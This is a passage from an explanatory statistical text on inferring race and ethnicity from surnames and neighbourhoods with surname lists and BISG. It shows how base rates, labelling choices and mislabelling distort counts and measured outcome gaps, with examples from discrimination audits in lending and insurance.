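In 1920, about one in 2,800 non-Korean Californians had a surname on the Korean list, but only about one in 6,800 Californians was Korean, so the list counted nearly three times as many Koreans as there were. The Japanese list had similar sensitivity and slightly lower specificity, but it undercounted Japanese people by almost half because they were 2% of the population, well above the list's break-even share, at which false positives equal missed cases.

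California's Filipino population grew thirteenfold in ten years, which provided a natural experiment for the Filipino list. The list's positive predictive value rose from 13% to 68%, although its false-positive rate (100% minus specificity) barely changed. Sensitivity doubled from 10%, which accounts for part of the rise, but the larger Filipino share alone would have raised predictive value to just over 50%.

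The language-model lists behind *ℓBISG* had the same problem in the 1900 US census. Only 0.4% of non-Asian people had a surname on the Chinese list, including some White people with names such as Law, Hay and Fay, which are also romanised Cantonese surnames. But White people outnumbered Asian people by more than 300 to one, so 81% of the people with a surname on the list were not Asian.

Leaving out surnames shared with other groups can keep a list's predictive value high, but it lowers sensitivity. Lauderdale and Kestenbaum made one set of lists for records already known to be of Asian people and a stricter set for the general population. Among Asian householders, the Indian list had a predictive value of 98% and a sensitivity of 51%. Among all householders, the figures for the stricter Indian list were 77% and 38%. The stricter Filipino list left out every name on the Census Bureau's Spanish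 surname list. This kept its predictive value at 86%, but its sensitivity was 29%, compared with 71% for the first version.

A change in the minority share can also be mistaken for a change in how accurately names identify ethnicity. *Surname lists to identify South Asian and Chinese ethnicity from secondary data* (Shah, Chiu and colleagues, 2010) checked two lists against the ethnicity that 69,859 survey respondents in Ontario, Canada, reported. The South Asian list's predictive value was 95% among people who had immigrated in the previous ten years and 59% among the Canadian-born. Shah and colleagues suggest that marriage, mixed parentage and weaker ethnic identification explain the lower figure. But their data imply that South Asians were about 27% of the recent immigrants and only 0.6% of the Canadian-born. If the list had the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, its predictive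 value would be 98% among the recent immigrants and below 50% among the Canadian-born. The difference in share is enough to explain the whole drop, whether or not the other causes contributed.

### Undercounting with the most probable group

Unlike a surname list, BISG accounts for how common a group is. If an analyst uses BISG to assign each person to the most probable group, it usually errs in the opposite direction from a surname list, by classifying members of small groups as part of the majority.

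When the true share is 1%, a person whose name the classifier above labels as a minority name has a 32% chance of being a member, so the majority is still the most probable group for that person. An analyst who assigns each person to the most probable group will therefore label nobody as a member, and the apparent share drops from 2.9% to zero. If the true share exceeds about 2.1%, the chance passes 50% and the analyst will label everybody with such a name as a member.

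This example has only two kinds of name, so the switch is abrupt. In real data, probabilities vary from person to person, but a small group that shares many names with the majority still usually loses more people than it gains.

*ℓBISG* measured the effect among Florida's voters, using standard BISG with the racial make-up of each voter's census block. Hard labels overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. An English study, *Use of name recognition software, census data and multiple imputation*, shows that the undercount can be worse for groups whose names the software does not recognise. It combined name software with other information to predict the ethnicity of cancer patients, and compared the predictions with hospital records. The last column below gives the number of people labelled as belonging to each group as a percentage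 of the true number, calculated as sensitivity divided by positive predictive value.

| Group | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | People labelled, as a share of the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 99.7% | 98.2% | 102% |
| South Asian | 94.7% | 90.4% | 105% |
| Black | 20.4% | 63.6% | 32% |
| Chinese or Other | 21.0% | 57.6% | 36% |
| Mixed | 0% | none labelled | 0% |

The count of White patients is only 2% too high, but there are so many of them that this excess accounts for most of the missing Black, Chinese and Mixed patients. South Asian patients are not undercounted in this way because their names are distinctive enough to outweigh their small share. Using only the ethnic make-up of the patient's area, with a cut-off of 50%, gave a sensitivity of 7.4% for South Asian patients.

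The direction of the error therefore depends on the method as well as the group. In a town where 1% of residents belong to a minority, a surname list may produce a count three times the true number, while a method that assigns each person to the most probable group may produce a count of zero, even if both use the same names.

### Why averaging probabilities does better

Averaging the group probabilities avoids both errors if the probabilities are calibrated. In the 1% example, 293 people in 10,000 each have a 32.4% probability of being members, and these probabilities add up to 95 people. The other 9,707 each have a probability of about 0.05%, which adds another five. The total is 100, which matches the true number.

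In Florida, averaging BISG's probabilities reduced the error in the White share from +5.8 to −1.4 points and the error in the Black share from −2.2 to −0.8. Across five racial categories, the average error fell from 2.3 to 1.0 points.

The remaining errors exist because BISG is not perfectly calibrated, and they can be large for small groups. Greengard and Gelman added up BISG's probabilities for Florida voters in 2020, using census-based inputs. The total was more than 25% too high for Asian and Pacific Islander voters and more than 100% too high for American Indian and Alaska Native voters. Overestimating a group's share of the population by half a percentage point doubles the estimated size of a group whose true share is 0.5%, but adds less than 1% to the estimate for a group whose true share is 60%.

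### How the surname Lee changes sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity depend on who lives in a place, although the calculations so far treat them as constant. Suppose an analyst adds Lee to a list of Asian surnames. The 2020 Census figures that HowManyOfMe reproduces imply that about 0.3% of Black Americans are named Lee, compared with 0.1% of White Americans and 0.03% of Hispanic Americans. If those rates hold locally, adding Lee produces about nine times as many false positives among Black residents as among the same number of Hispanic residents. The list's specificity is therefore lower in a mostly Black district than in a mostly Hispanic one, even if both have the same Asian share.

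Leaving Lee out lowers sensitivity instead, more in some places than in others. Shah and colleagues left it off their Chinese list because other groups use it too. Ontario's health register has 49,898 people named Lee, compared with 34,567 named Wong, the most common surname on the list. Lee ranked first on both kinds of certificate in 2023 in the State of Hawaii's *Most Common Surnames on Birth and Death Certificates*. A list without Lee would miss more Asian people in a Chinese or Korean community than in an Indian one, where the name is rare.

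The same happens whenever a category combines communities with different names. Lauderdale and Kestenbaum's lists identified 74% of Vietnamese householders but only 29% of Filipino ones. A merged list would have a sensitivity of about 65% where four fifths of these householders were Vietnamese and the rest Filipino, and about 38% where the proportions were reversed.

With BISG, the neighbourhood also affects which label a person gets. In the worked example with two neighbourhoods, an analyst using hard labels would miss every Asian person named Lee in the city district and identify every one in the suburb. The method's error rates therefore vary by neighbourhood, and no single pair of rates describes it.

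### Balanced and representative test samples

To get precise results for small groups, researchers often test a method on equal numbers of people from each group, as Dasanaike did with US voters. The sensitivity measured for each group also applies to the whole population if the people sampled are typical of their group. Overall accuracy and predictive value depend on each group's share of the people tested, so they do not apply to a population with different shares.

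Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' sensitivities, weighted by each group's share of the people classified. In the balanced North Carolina sample, BISG with surname and county was 68.9% accurate. Accuracy rises to 77.0% when the groups are weighted by their shares of the state's voters in Kenny and colleagues' data, leaving out voters of other races, mainly because 70% of the included voters are White.

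Re-weighting can also change which method looks best. On the balanced sample, Gemini 3.0 Flash was more accurate than BISG with full names (83.5% against 78.4%). With the electorate's real shares, BISG was more accurate (85.8% against 83.4%) because it is better at identifying White voters. The balanced figures are still the better guide for a researcher who cares equally about every group.

The make-up of the sample also explains much of the variation between published accuracy figures. BISG was 84.5% accurate on a set of local elected officials that Dasanaike also used, and 68.2% accurate on the balanced Florida sample. About 65% of the officials were White. If the rest were divided equally among the other three groups, BISG's Florida sensitivities for each group would give an overall accuracy of 78%. The change in make-up would then account for about 10 of the 16 points, and differences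 in the people or the data would account for the rest.

Predictive value needs the same correction, and the change can be much larger. Suppose a test of the classifier in the worked example includes 500 members and 500 non-members. The classifier labels 475 members and 10 non-members as members, so its predictive value is 98%. To estimate predictive value in a population with a 1% minority, the analyst weights each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each member then counts as 1 / 50, or 0.02, of a person, and each non-member as 99 / 50, or 1.98. The 475 correct labels count as 9.5 and the 10 wrong ones as 19.8, so predictive value falls to 32%.

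The result depends heavily on those 10 people. If the sample had happened to include five false positives instead, the estimate would have been 49%. A balanced sample measures sensitivity for a rare group well, but estimating predictive value also requires many non-members, because each false positive represents many people.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An analyst who knows a method's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the apparent share to the true one. The formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, rearranges the equation for the apparent share:

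corrected share = [apparent share − (1 − *Sp*)] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

The correction subtracts the share of false positives expected if there were no members, then scales up the remainder to account for missed members. For the cancer registries, the apparent share was 1.54% and the false-positive rate was 0.57%. Dividing the difference, 0.97%, by 0.90 gives 1.08%, the share that the inspectors found. The match is exact because the error rates come from the same records. In practice, an analyst would measure the error rates on a validation sample and apply them to uninspected records.

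For a small group, this makes the corrected share very sensitive to error in the specificity. If the analyst assumed that Nam Pehchan's specificity was 98%, the expected false positives would be 2% of the records, more than the 1.54% that the program labelled, and the corrected share would be an impossible −0.5%. If the analyst instead estimated specificity from 500 people who were not South Asian and found three false positives, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate would run from 0.1% to 1.7%. The corrected share could then be anything from slightly below zero to 1.6%.

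Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero, but this biases averages across many places or samples because it removes errors in only one direction. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that estimates truncated in this way were too high on average when the true share was at most 5% and specificity was at most 95%. The bias almost disappeared without truncation.

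A larger validation sample does not help if it comes from a population with different error rates. An analyst who corrected California's 1920 count of Filipino surnames with the 1930 error rates would estimate between −40 and 150 Filipinos, depending on how the published rates were rounded, while enumerators had recorded 1,619. The false-positive rate was nearly the same in both years, but false positives made up almost all of the 1920 surname count, and the surname list was only half as sensitive in 1920 as in 1930.

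The correction also fails when a method cannot identify a group at all. The English cancer model labelled nobody Mixed, so its sensitivity for that group was 0% and its specificity 100%. The apparent Mixed share is therefore zero whatever the true share is, and the formula cannot be used because it divides by *Se* + *Sp* − 1, which is also zero.

### Adjusting probabilities to a new base rate

Group probabilities need adjusting when the population being studied has a different minority share, or base rate, from the population used to estimate them. The analyst multiplies each group's probability by the group's share of the population being studied, divides by its share of the original population, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

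Kozlowski and colleagues made this adjustment to their first-name data from mortgage applications. Among applicants named Doris, 76.7% were White and 13.5% were Black. Adjusting to the census shares multiplies the Black figure by 12.4 / 4.2, or 2.95, and the White figure by 66.1 / 82.6, or 0.80. After the figures for all groups are rescaled to sum to 100%, the probability that a person named Doris is Black is 33%.

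That may be a good estimate for the general population, but Kozlowski and colleagues were studying scientific authors. They estimated from surnames that 7.2% of US authors were Black and 24.5% were Asian, compared with 5.0% Asian in the census data. Adjusting to these shares instead gives a 24% probability that an author named Doris is Black, but any error in the shares carries over into the adjusted probabilities. The correction also requires knowing the group's share, which is often what the researcher wants to find.

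Adjusting for the true share can make the estimates worse if members of each group in the new population have a different mix of names and addresses from members in the old one. In the CFPB's mortgage test, for example, 81% of applicants were Black in the band where BISG's probabilities of being Black averaged 85%. Adjusting for the fact that 6.2% of all applicants were Black, compared with 12% of the national population, lowers the 85% to 73%, which is further from the true figure.

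The adjustment probably overshoots because BISG had already made part of it. Mortgage applicants tended to have surnames and addresses that suggested a lower chance of being Black, so their average BISG probability of being Black was 7.5%, much closer to 6.2% than to 12%. Dividing by the national share then corrects for part of the same difference again.

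## What mistaken labels do to an estimated gap

Labelling errors distort comparisons between groups as well as counts of them. If an analyst compares the approval rates of loan applicants labelled Black and White, each rate includes some applicants from the other group. This mixing tends to make the groups look more alike than they are. Errors can also exaggerate a gap if the mislabelled people differ from the rest of their own group in the outcome being studied.

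### Errors unrelated to the outcome

Suppose lenders approve 70% of majority applicants and 60% of minority applicants, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. An analyst who has only inferred labels compares people labelled majority with people labelled minority. Assume for now that labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome within each group, so the approval rates are still 70% for majority applicants and 60% for minority applicants whether or not they are labelled correctly.

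The fraction who are minority members is the positive predictive value among people labelled minority, and 1 − negative predictive value among people labelled majority. The approval rates of the two labelled groups are therefore 70% minus 10 points × positive predictive value, and 70% minus 10 points × (1 − negative predictive value). The difference between the two rates is the gap that the analyst measures:

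measured gap = true gap × (positive predictive value + negative predictive value − 1)

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". The table applies the formula to the classifier from the previous section, which has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| Minority share | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Approval rate, labelled minority | Approval rate, labelled majority | Measured gap |
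|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 60.2% | 69.5% | 9.3 points |
| 14% | 88.5% | 99.2% | 61.1% | 69.9% | 8.8 points |
| 5% | 71.4% | 99.7% | 62.9% | 70.0% | 7.1 points |
| 1% | 32.4% | 99.9% | 66.8% | 70.0% | 3.2 points |

When the minority is small, almost everyone labelled majority belongs there, so the measured gap is roughly the true gap times the positive predictive value. At a minority share of 1%, the measured gap is about a third of the true gap. An analyst who compared a town with a 1% minority and a town with a 14% minority might conclude that lenders treat the minority much better in the first town, even if they treat it identically in both. A larger sample would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias.

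Labels with poor sensitivity can still capture most of a gap. In the CFPB's mortgage data, labels with an 80% threshold miss 61% of Black applicants, but their predictive values of 89% and 96% give a factor of 0.85, so a true gap of 10 points would be estimated as 8.5. This holds only if the Black applicants the labels miss have the same average outcome as those they identify.

Chasalow and colleagues derive the same result in terms of errors. To get the bias, they add the share of people labelled minority who belong to the majority to the share of people labelled majority who belong to the minority, then multiply the sum by minus the true gap. Each share is 1 minus the corresponding predictive value, so the two formulas are equivalent. Their derivation is for a single place and assumes that the outcome is unrelated to the name among members of the same group there.

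In their proof, the analyst has the exact group probability for every name, so the shrinkage comes from turning the probabilities into labels, not from errors in the probabilities. Under the same assumption, mislabelling can hide a gap but cannot create one, because a true gap of zero stays at zero.

### Several groups in a regression

Audits for discrimination usually compare several groups at once. Analysts use a regression to estimate how far each group's average outcome is from that of a reference group, and can hold other factors such as age constant. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, analyse regressions that use inferred labels instead of self-reported race. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome and the regression has no other variables, the average for each labelled group is a weighted average of the true group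 averages, where each weight is that true group's share of the people with the label.

With more than two groups, mislabelling can make a particular gap look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose the true gap with White people is 2 points for Asian people and 12 points for Hispanic people. If a fifth of the people labelled Asian are really Hispanic, and the White labels are all correct, the measured Asian gap is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or 4 points, twice the true figure. Xin and colleagues prove that if mislabelling swaps equal numbers of people between every pair of groups, the overall spread between groups must shrink, to a close approximation in large samples, but their result does not guarantee that each separate gap shrinks.

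They tested the effect on car insurance in North Carolina. They took 1,851,858 voters with driving licences from the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters, and assigned each voter the most probable race according to BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names. A comparison website provided the average monthly premium for each combination of ZIP code, age group and gender. All the prices were for a hypothetical driver with good credit, a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord. Everyone of the same age group and gender in a ZIP code therefore has the same premium, whatever their race, so racial gaps can arise only from differences in where people live, their age and their gender.

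The table shows how much more each group pays per month than White voters. To isolate the effect of mixing in the middle column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for that voter's self-reported group, then compared these averages across the inferred labels.

| Group | Gap by self-reported race | Gap with mixing alone | Gap by inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
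| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The confusion matrix explains the middle column. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% had reported being Black, 21.6% White and 4.5% another group. Xin and colleagues present the 73.9% as accuracy, but it is the positive predictive value, and the sensitivity was only 64.7%. This mixture puts the average for people labelled Black $2.08 above the true White average. But 10.7% of the people labelled White were Black, and together with smaller numbers from other groups they raise the average for that label by $0.37. That leaves a gap of $1.71 between the two labels, so mixing alone would hide more than a third of the true Black–White gap.

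For Black voters, the gap that an auditor would measure, shown in the last column, is twice as large as mixing predicts and 29% larger than the true gap. The overstatement persists when the regression includes other variables. With age and gender held constant, the Black–White gap is $2.55 by self-reported race and $3.26 by inferred race. Adding the ZIP code's median family income, poverty rate and unemployment rate reduces the gaps to $1.74 and $2.27. For the other groups, the gaps by inferred and self-reported race differ by no more than about 5% with these controls.

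Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this large among 1.85 million people. Premiums vary by ZIP code, which BIFSG also uses to infer race. A Black voter in a mostly White ZIP code is therefore more likely to be labeled White and also pays that area's premium. The same applies to White voters in mostly Black ZIP codes, who are more likely to be labeled Black.

Xin and colleagues found that BIFSG exaggerates how concentrated groups are. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number expected from the average across all 100 ZIP codes, the number labelled Black rose by about 122. (Their written formula subtracts the labelled count from the true one, but the published averages match the confusion matrix only if the true count is subtracted from the labelled one.) The errors this pattern did not explain still correlated with premiums after the researchers accounted for the economic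 measures.

The design makes a strong link between errors and prices almost inevitable because it removes every difference between drivers except place, age and gender. An insurer's real prices also depend on driving records and other personal details, so the size of the overstatement may differ in a real audit. The same mechanism could affect any outcome that varies with place.

### When mislabelled people are different

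The attenuation formula fails when people with some outcomes are more likely than others to get the wrong label. For example, suppose a population has 800 majority members, who earn $60,000 on average, and 200 minority members. A method labels all the majority members correctly but labels 80 of the minority members as majority. These 80 live in richer, mostly majority neighbourhoods and earn $55,000 on average, while the other 120 average $40,000.

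The true minority average is $46,000, so the true gap is $14,000. The analyst sees a minority of 120 people who earn $40,000 and a majority of 880 who earn about $59,500, and measures a gap of $19,500. Removing the 80 richer members lowers the minority average by $6,000, while adding them to the much larger majority lowers the majority average by only about $500. If the errors had been unrelated to income, the measured gap would have been $12,700 under the attenuation formula.

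The next table varies only the average income of the 80 mislabelled people. A negative gap means the minority earns more.

| Average income of the 80 | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $24,000 | $17,300 |
| $40,000 | $20,000 | $18,200 |
| $43,700 | $18,500 | $18,500 |
| $55,000 | $14,000 | $19,500 |
| $100,000 | −$4,000 | $23,600 |

In this example, the labels lead to an overstated gap once the mislabelled members earn about 9% more than the rest of the minority. In the last row, the minority is richer than the majority but appears much poorer when the labels are used. An analyst who assumed attenuation and scaled up the measured gap would increase the error. With the original figures, dividing the measured gap of $19,500 by the formula's factor of 0.91 gives $21,500, which is further from the true gap of $14,000.

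Argyle and Barber found that BISG most often misclassifies Black voters in wealthy areas and White voters in poor ones, so its labels could overstate the income gap between the two groups.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, give an extreme example with loans. A rich neighbourhood has 70 majority and 30 minority applicants, and a poor one has 30 majority and 70 minority applicants. Lenders approve everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one. They therefore approve 70% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants, a true gap of 40 points. An analyst who labels everyone by the larger group in their neighbourhood measures approval rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

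A small change to this example reverses the error. Suppose lenders ignore the neighbourhood and approve 70% of majority applicants and 30% of minority applicants in both. The true gap is still 40 points and the labels are the same, but the analyst now measures approval rates of 58% in the rich neighbourhood and 42% in the poor one, a gap of 16 points.

Labels based on place can exaggerate the estimated gap between groups when outcomes differ between neighbourhoods. But if majority applicants do better than minority applicants from the same neighbourhood, mislabelling that mixes the two groups shrinks the estimated gap. Most real data contain both kinds of difference, so the direction of the error depends on which is stronger.

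Chasalow and colleagues' general formula also separates these effects. Two of its four terms measure mixing, which involves the difference between the groups. The other two compare mislabeled people with correctly labeled people from the same group. If the two have the same average outcome within each group, these last terms are zero and the formula reduces to the attenuation formula. An analyst cannot calculate the terms from inferred labels alone, because that requires knowing who was mislabeled.

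### Lending studies that found gaps too large

The CFPB used BISG to infer borrowers' race when it examined dealer markups, the extra interest that car dealers add to a lender's rate. In 2013 it acted with the Department of Justice against Ally Bank. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a $98 million fine, although $80 million of it was compensation for borrowers. Cases against Honda's finance company and Fifth Third Bank followed in 2015, and one against Toyota's finance company in 2016. Republican staff of a House committee called the agency's work "junk science" in the title of a report.

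Lenders argued that BISG made the gaps look too large. Baines and Courchane made this case in a 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, a trade group for lenders. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* reports that they could not reproduce the BISG measure from the CFPB's published code. They also tested BISG on mortgages, where applicants report their race, and the regressions tended to overstate racial gaps.

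The industry paid for that study, but an economist at a bank regulator reached a similar conclusion. Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, compared race inferred by several methods with the race mortgage applicants had reported. BISG predicted reported race better than surname or location alone, but according to Xin and colleagues, its labels still tended to overstate gaps.

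Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public data omit names, so they inferred race only from the make-up of the census tract, a small area with a few thousand residents. They assigned an applicant to a group if that group's share of the tract exceeded a cut-off of 50%, 80% or 90%, and dropped everyone else. The estimated approval rate was accurate for White applicants but too low for Black and Hispanic applicants, which overstated both groups' gaps with White applicants.

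The overstatement came mainly from differences between places. Lenders approved Black applicants from tracts above the cut-off less often than those from other tracts, so the labels left out the more successful Black applicants. White applicants also did better than Black applicants in the same kind of tract, which reduced the measured gap, but not by enough to cancel the overstatement.

Higher cut-offs made the overstatement worse. As the cut-off rose from 50% to 90%, the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the remaining Black applicants came from increasingly segregated tracts. A strict cut-off improves predictive value, which reduces attenuation, but it can also make labelled people less typical of their group. Chen and colleagues warn against choosing a low cut-off just because its error is smaller, since the smaller error depends on two opposing errors happening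 to cancel.

These results do not show whether the gaps in the auto cases were too large. The borrowers' self-reported race was unavailable, and dealer markups may vary across neighbourhoods differently from mortgage approvals. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) also point out, in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, that the CFPB did not publish how it turned BISG probabilities into estimated gaps. Zhang assumed that the agency put the probabilities directly into a regression. If it did, tests of hard labels are only indirect evidence about its estimates.

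### Lending studies that found gaps too small

*Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite error in small-business lending. The study used applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards each application to several lenders. Applicants did not report their race, so the researchers found LinkedIn photographs of about 12,000 of them, classified the photographs by race with software and checked the results by hand.

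This benchmark measures how others are likely to perceive a person's race, and it also agrees well with self-reports. In a separate set of government-backed loans, the photograph-based label had a correlation of 0.87 with self-reported Black identity, compared with 0.37 for a BISG label. Greenwald and colleagues assigned BISG labels at random according to each applicant's probabilities, so an applicant with a 30% probability of being Black had a 30% chance of being labeled Black.

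Classifying applicants by photograph gives lender approval rates of 6.2% for applications from Black applicants and 8.5% for the rest, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. Classifying them by BISG gives rates of 7.0% and 8.3%, a gap of 1.3 points. The researchers report that BISG understated the gap by 43%. The table shows the approval rates behind these averages.

| Race by photograph | Labelled Black by BISG | Not labelled Black by BISG |
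|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.6% | 6.7% |
| Not Black | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The applicants whom BISG wrongly labelled Black had a much higher approval rate than the Black applicants it identified, so they raised the average for the Black label. Lenders also approved the Black applicants whom BISG missed at a higher rate than those it identified. On its own, this second difference would make the estimated gap too large, but it was too small to offset the effect of mixing groups under the same label.

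The published rates imply that BISG found about 45% of the Black applicants and that about 55% of its Black labels were correct. If those errors were unrelated to approval, the attenuation formula would predict a measured gap of about 1.0 point. The measured gap was actually 1.3 points, which suggests that errors related to approval restored about 0.3 points of the gap. This calculation is approximate and uses rounded rates.

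BISG still understated the gap when Greenwald and colleagues compared applications to the same lender and accounted for the year and the amount requested. The estimated Black gap was 1.8 points using labels from photographs and 1.1 points using BISG. When they put both labels into the same regression, the photograph-based gap fell only slightly, to 1.6 points, and the BISG label was no longer statistically significant.

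The researchers suggest that regulation itself might contribute. If lenders know that regulators use BISG, they can improve their apparent record by approving applicants with a high BISG probability of being Black, whether or not they are Black. In the researchers' theoretical model, a lender that eliminates the gap visible to the regulator still has about a quarter of its original true gap.

The approval rates give little direct support for this explanation. The model predicts that lenders will favour Black applicants whom BISG identifies over those it misses, but the identified applicants were approved less often. Non-Black applicants labelled Black were approved only slightly more often than other non-Black applicants. The Black applicants whom BISG missed tended to live in richer areas, which could conceal a response to regulation, but the mixing of groups through mislabelling is enough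 to explain the smaller gap.

The sample is also selective. The researchers obtained photographs for only 11,190 of the 160,942 firms, and an applicant needed a LinkedIn profile that matched the business. They had no measure of each applicant's credit risk, so the 2.3-point gap in approvals does not by itself show discrimination.

### How both results can be right

The lending studies examine different loans and also assign labels differently. A strict cut-off selects Black applicants from heavily Black neighbourhoods, whose approval rates may be unusually low. Labels drawn at random in proportion to BISG probabilities also mark many non-Black people in mixed neighbourhoods as Black, which mixes the groups more. Using one set of mortgage records, Chen and colleagues found that labels based on a cut-off overstated the gaps, while estimates that used the probabilities as weights understated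 them.

Hard labels can also understate gaps, so the choice of label is not the whole explanation. Fisher and colleagues used 54,248 applications for home-purchase mortgages in the Los Angeles area in 2023, in which Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of White applicants'. Public mortgage records omit surnames, so the researchers gave each applicant a surname drawn at random from those of the applicant's own race, and repeated this 10,000 times. Labels based on the most probable group and on a 50% cut-off both made the approval rates look more equal than they were.

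Two features of this test make it more likely to understate the gap. Only 3.4% of the applicants were Black, so even a small error rate among the other applicants could mean that many people labelled Black were not. Surnames were also random within each race, so among applicants of the same race they were unrelated to the chance of approval. In real records, a surname might be related to approval within a racial group, for example because it reflects a particular immigrant community or family background.

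An estimated gap of zero based on inferred labels can therefore have several causes. The groups may have the same outcomes, mislabelling may have mixed the groups and hidden most of a real gap, or labelling errors related to the outcome may have cancelled out a real gap. Adding other variables to the regression does not necessarily solve the problem, as the insurance data show.

The same doubt applies to current audits. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, used BISG to study 79,251 personal loans that an online lending platform made in 2019. They compared profits instead of approval rates, reasoning that loans to each group should be about equally profitable if a lender prices risk accurately. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They concluded that the platform underestimated Black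 borrowers' risk and charged them comparatively favourable rates.

Using each borrower's most probable race instead of probabilities gave a similar result, so the finding does not depend on one way of using BISG, but both analyses share BISG's errors. If Black borrowers whom BISG tends to miss are more profitable than those it identifies, part of the 0.6-point difference between Black borrowers and the next-lowest group could come from mislabelling. If the two sets of Black borrowers are equally profitable, mixing borrowers from different groups would make the measured difference too small. Telling these possibilities apart would require a sample of borrowers with self-reported race.

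### Inferred race in US lending and insurance rules

The direction of the error matters in law because a measured gap can start a case. US courts have interpreted federal lending laws as covering disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group without a sufficient business reason, even unintentionally. Coots and colleagues explain that a claimant must identify a policy that produces a statistically significant gap. The lender must then justify the policy, and courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a business reason. Attenuation could block a valid claim, while outcome-related error could make a lender defend a gap that does not exist.

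Federal agencies have used statistical tests for disparate impact less since the auto cases, and by April 2026 the CFPB had decided to abandon such tests. Lenders can still test their own decisions, but they may have less reason to do so. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people who work in or around fair lending, found that lenders varied widely in how they tested for discrimination and that government examinations had been the main reason for their compliance work. Ending the examinations' statistical tests could therefore reduce the use of BISG even where the law still permits it.

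States have moved towards asking insurers to test themselves. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators, adopted a model bulletin that calls for insurers to test AI systems for errors, bias and unfair discrimination. New York issued its own guidance in July 2024, which encourages insurers to measure whether their underwriting and prices disadvantage protected groups. Insurers may infer group membership with accepted statistical methods, and New York does not prescribe a method or expect them to collect additional data on race.

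Colorado has proposed the most specific test. A 2021 law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. In September 2023 the state's insurance division published a draft testing rule for life insurance, which was still a draft when Xin and colleagues described it in March 2026. Each year, insurers would infer applicants' race with BIFSG, then run regressions on approvals and premiums, controlling for policy type and size and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. A gap that was statistically significant and larger than a set threshold would trigger tests of the individual data sources.

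Life insurers objected that the draft was too rigid. In June 2024, their trade association proposed an alternative that would let companies choose the control variables and use BISG, BIFSG or another approved method. Companies would also test only for gaps that their models did not already account for, which is narrower than testing whether groups receive different prices or decisions.

A fixed threshold can treat two insurers differently even if their true gaps are the same. Suppose a rule flags any measured gap of at least 5 points, and two insurers each have a true approval gap of 10 points. With the classifier in the attenuation table, an insurer whose applicants are 14% minority would have a measured gap of 8.8 points and face further tests, while one whose applicants are 1% minority would have a measured gap of 3.2 points and pass. Either figure could be higher or lower if errors were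 also related to approval, so a regulator would need to know the predictive values and the outcomes of mislabelled applicants before comparing the two companies.

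## Estimating gaps without assigning labels

An analyst can estimate an outcome gap from group probabilities without assigning anybody to a group. This keeps information that would be lost by assigning each person a single group, but it does not guarantee an accurate estimate. The records never link a person's outcome to their true group, so each method must make an assumption about how the two are related. Different assumptions can produce very different gaps from the same records.

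### Weighting people by probability

The weighted estimator counts each person partly in each group. Someone with a 30% probability of being Black counts as 0.3 of a Black person and 0.7 of a person from other groups. The average outcome for a group is then:

group's estimated average = sum of (probability × outcome) ÷ sum of probabilities

The estimated gap is the difference between two of these averages. Chen and colleagues proposed this estimator as an alternative to cut-offs and derived a formula for its error.

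The error arises among people who share a name and a place, and therefore have the same group probability. If 30% of the applicants with a certain surname in a certain neighbourhood are Black, the estimator attributes 30% of the approvals among them to Black applicants, even if lenders approved hardly any of the Black applicants. It therefore misses any difference between groups among people with the same name and place.

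Chen and colleagues express the error as a covariance, a measure of how group membership and outcome vary together among these people. For any one name and place, let *p* be the group's share, and let *d* be the average outcome of the group's members minus that of everyone else. The covariance is *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*, and the formula averages it over the whole population:

error in the group's average = −[average of *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*] ÷ (group's share of the population)

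If minority applicants do worse than majority applicants with the same name and place, *d* is negative for the minority, so the minority's estimated average is too high. The majority's estimated average is too low for the same reason, and the estimated gap is too small.

The formula already assumes that every probability is exactly right, so calibration alone does not remove the error. Take the earlier example of a rich neighbourhood that is 70% majority and a poor one that is 30% majority, where lenders approve 70% of majority and 30% of minority applicants in both, a true gap of 40 percentage points. The neighbourhood's make-up gives perfectly calibrated probabilities. The approval rates are 58% and 42%, so the weighted estimates are:

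- majority: 0.7 × 58% + 0.3 × 42% = 53.2%
- minority: 0.3 × 58% + 0.7 × 42% = 46.8%

The estimated gap is 6.4 points, which is even further from the truth than the 16 points that hard labels give.

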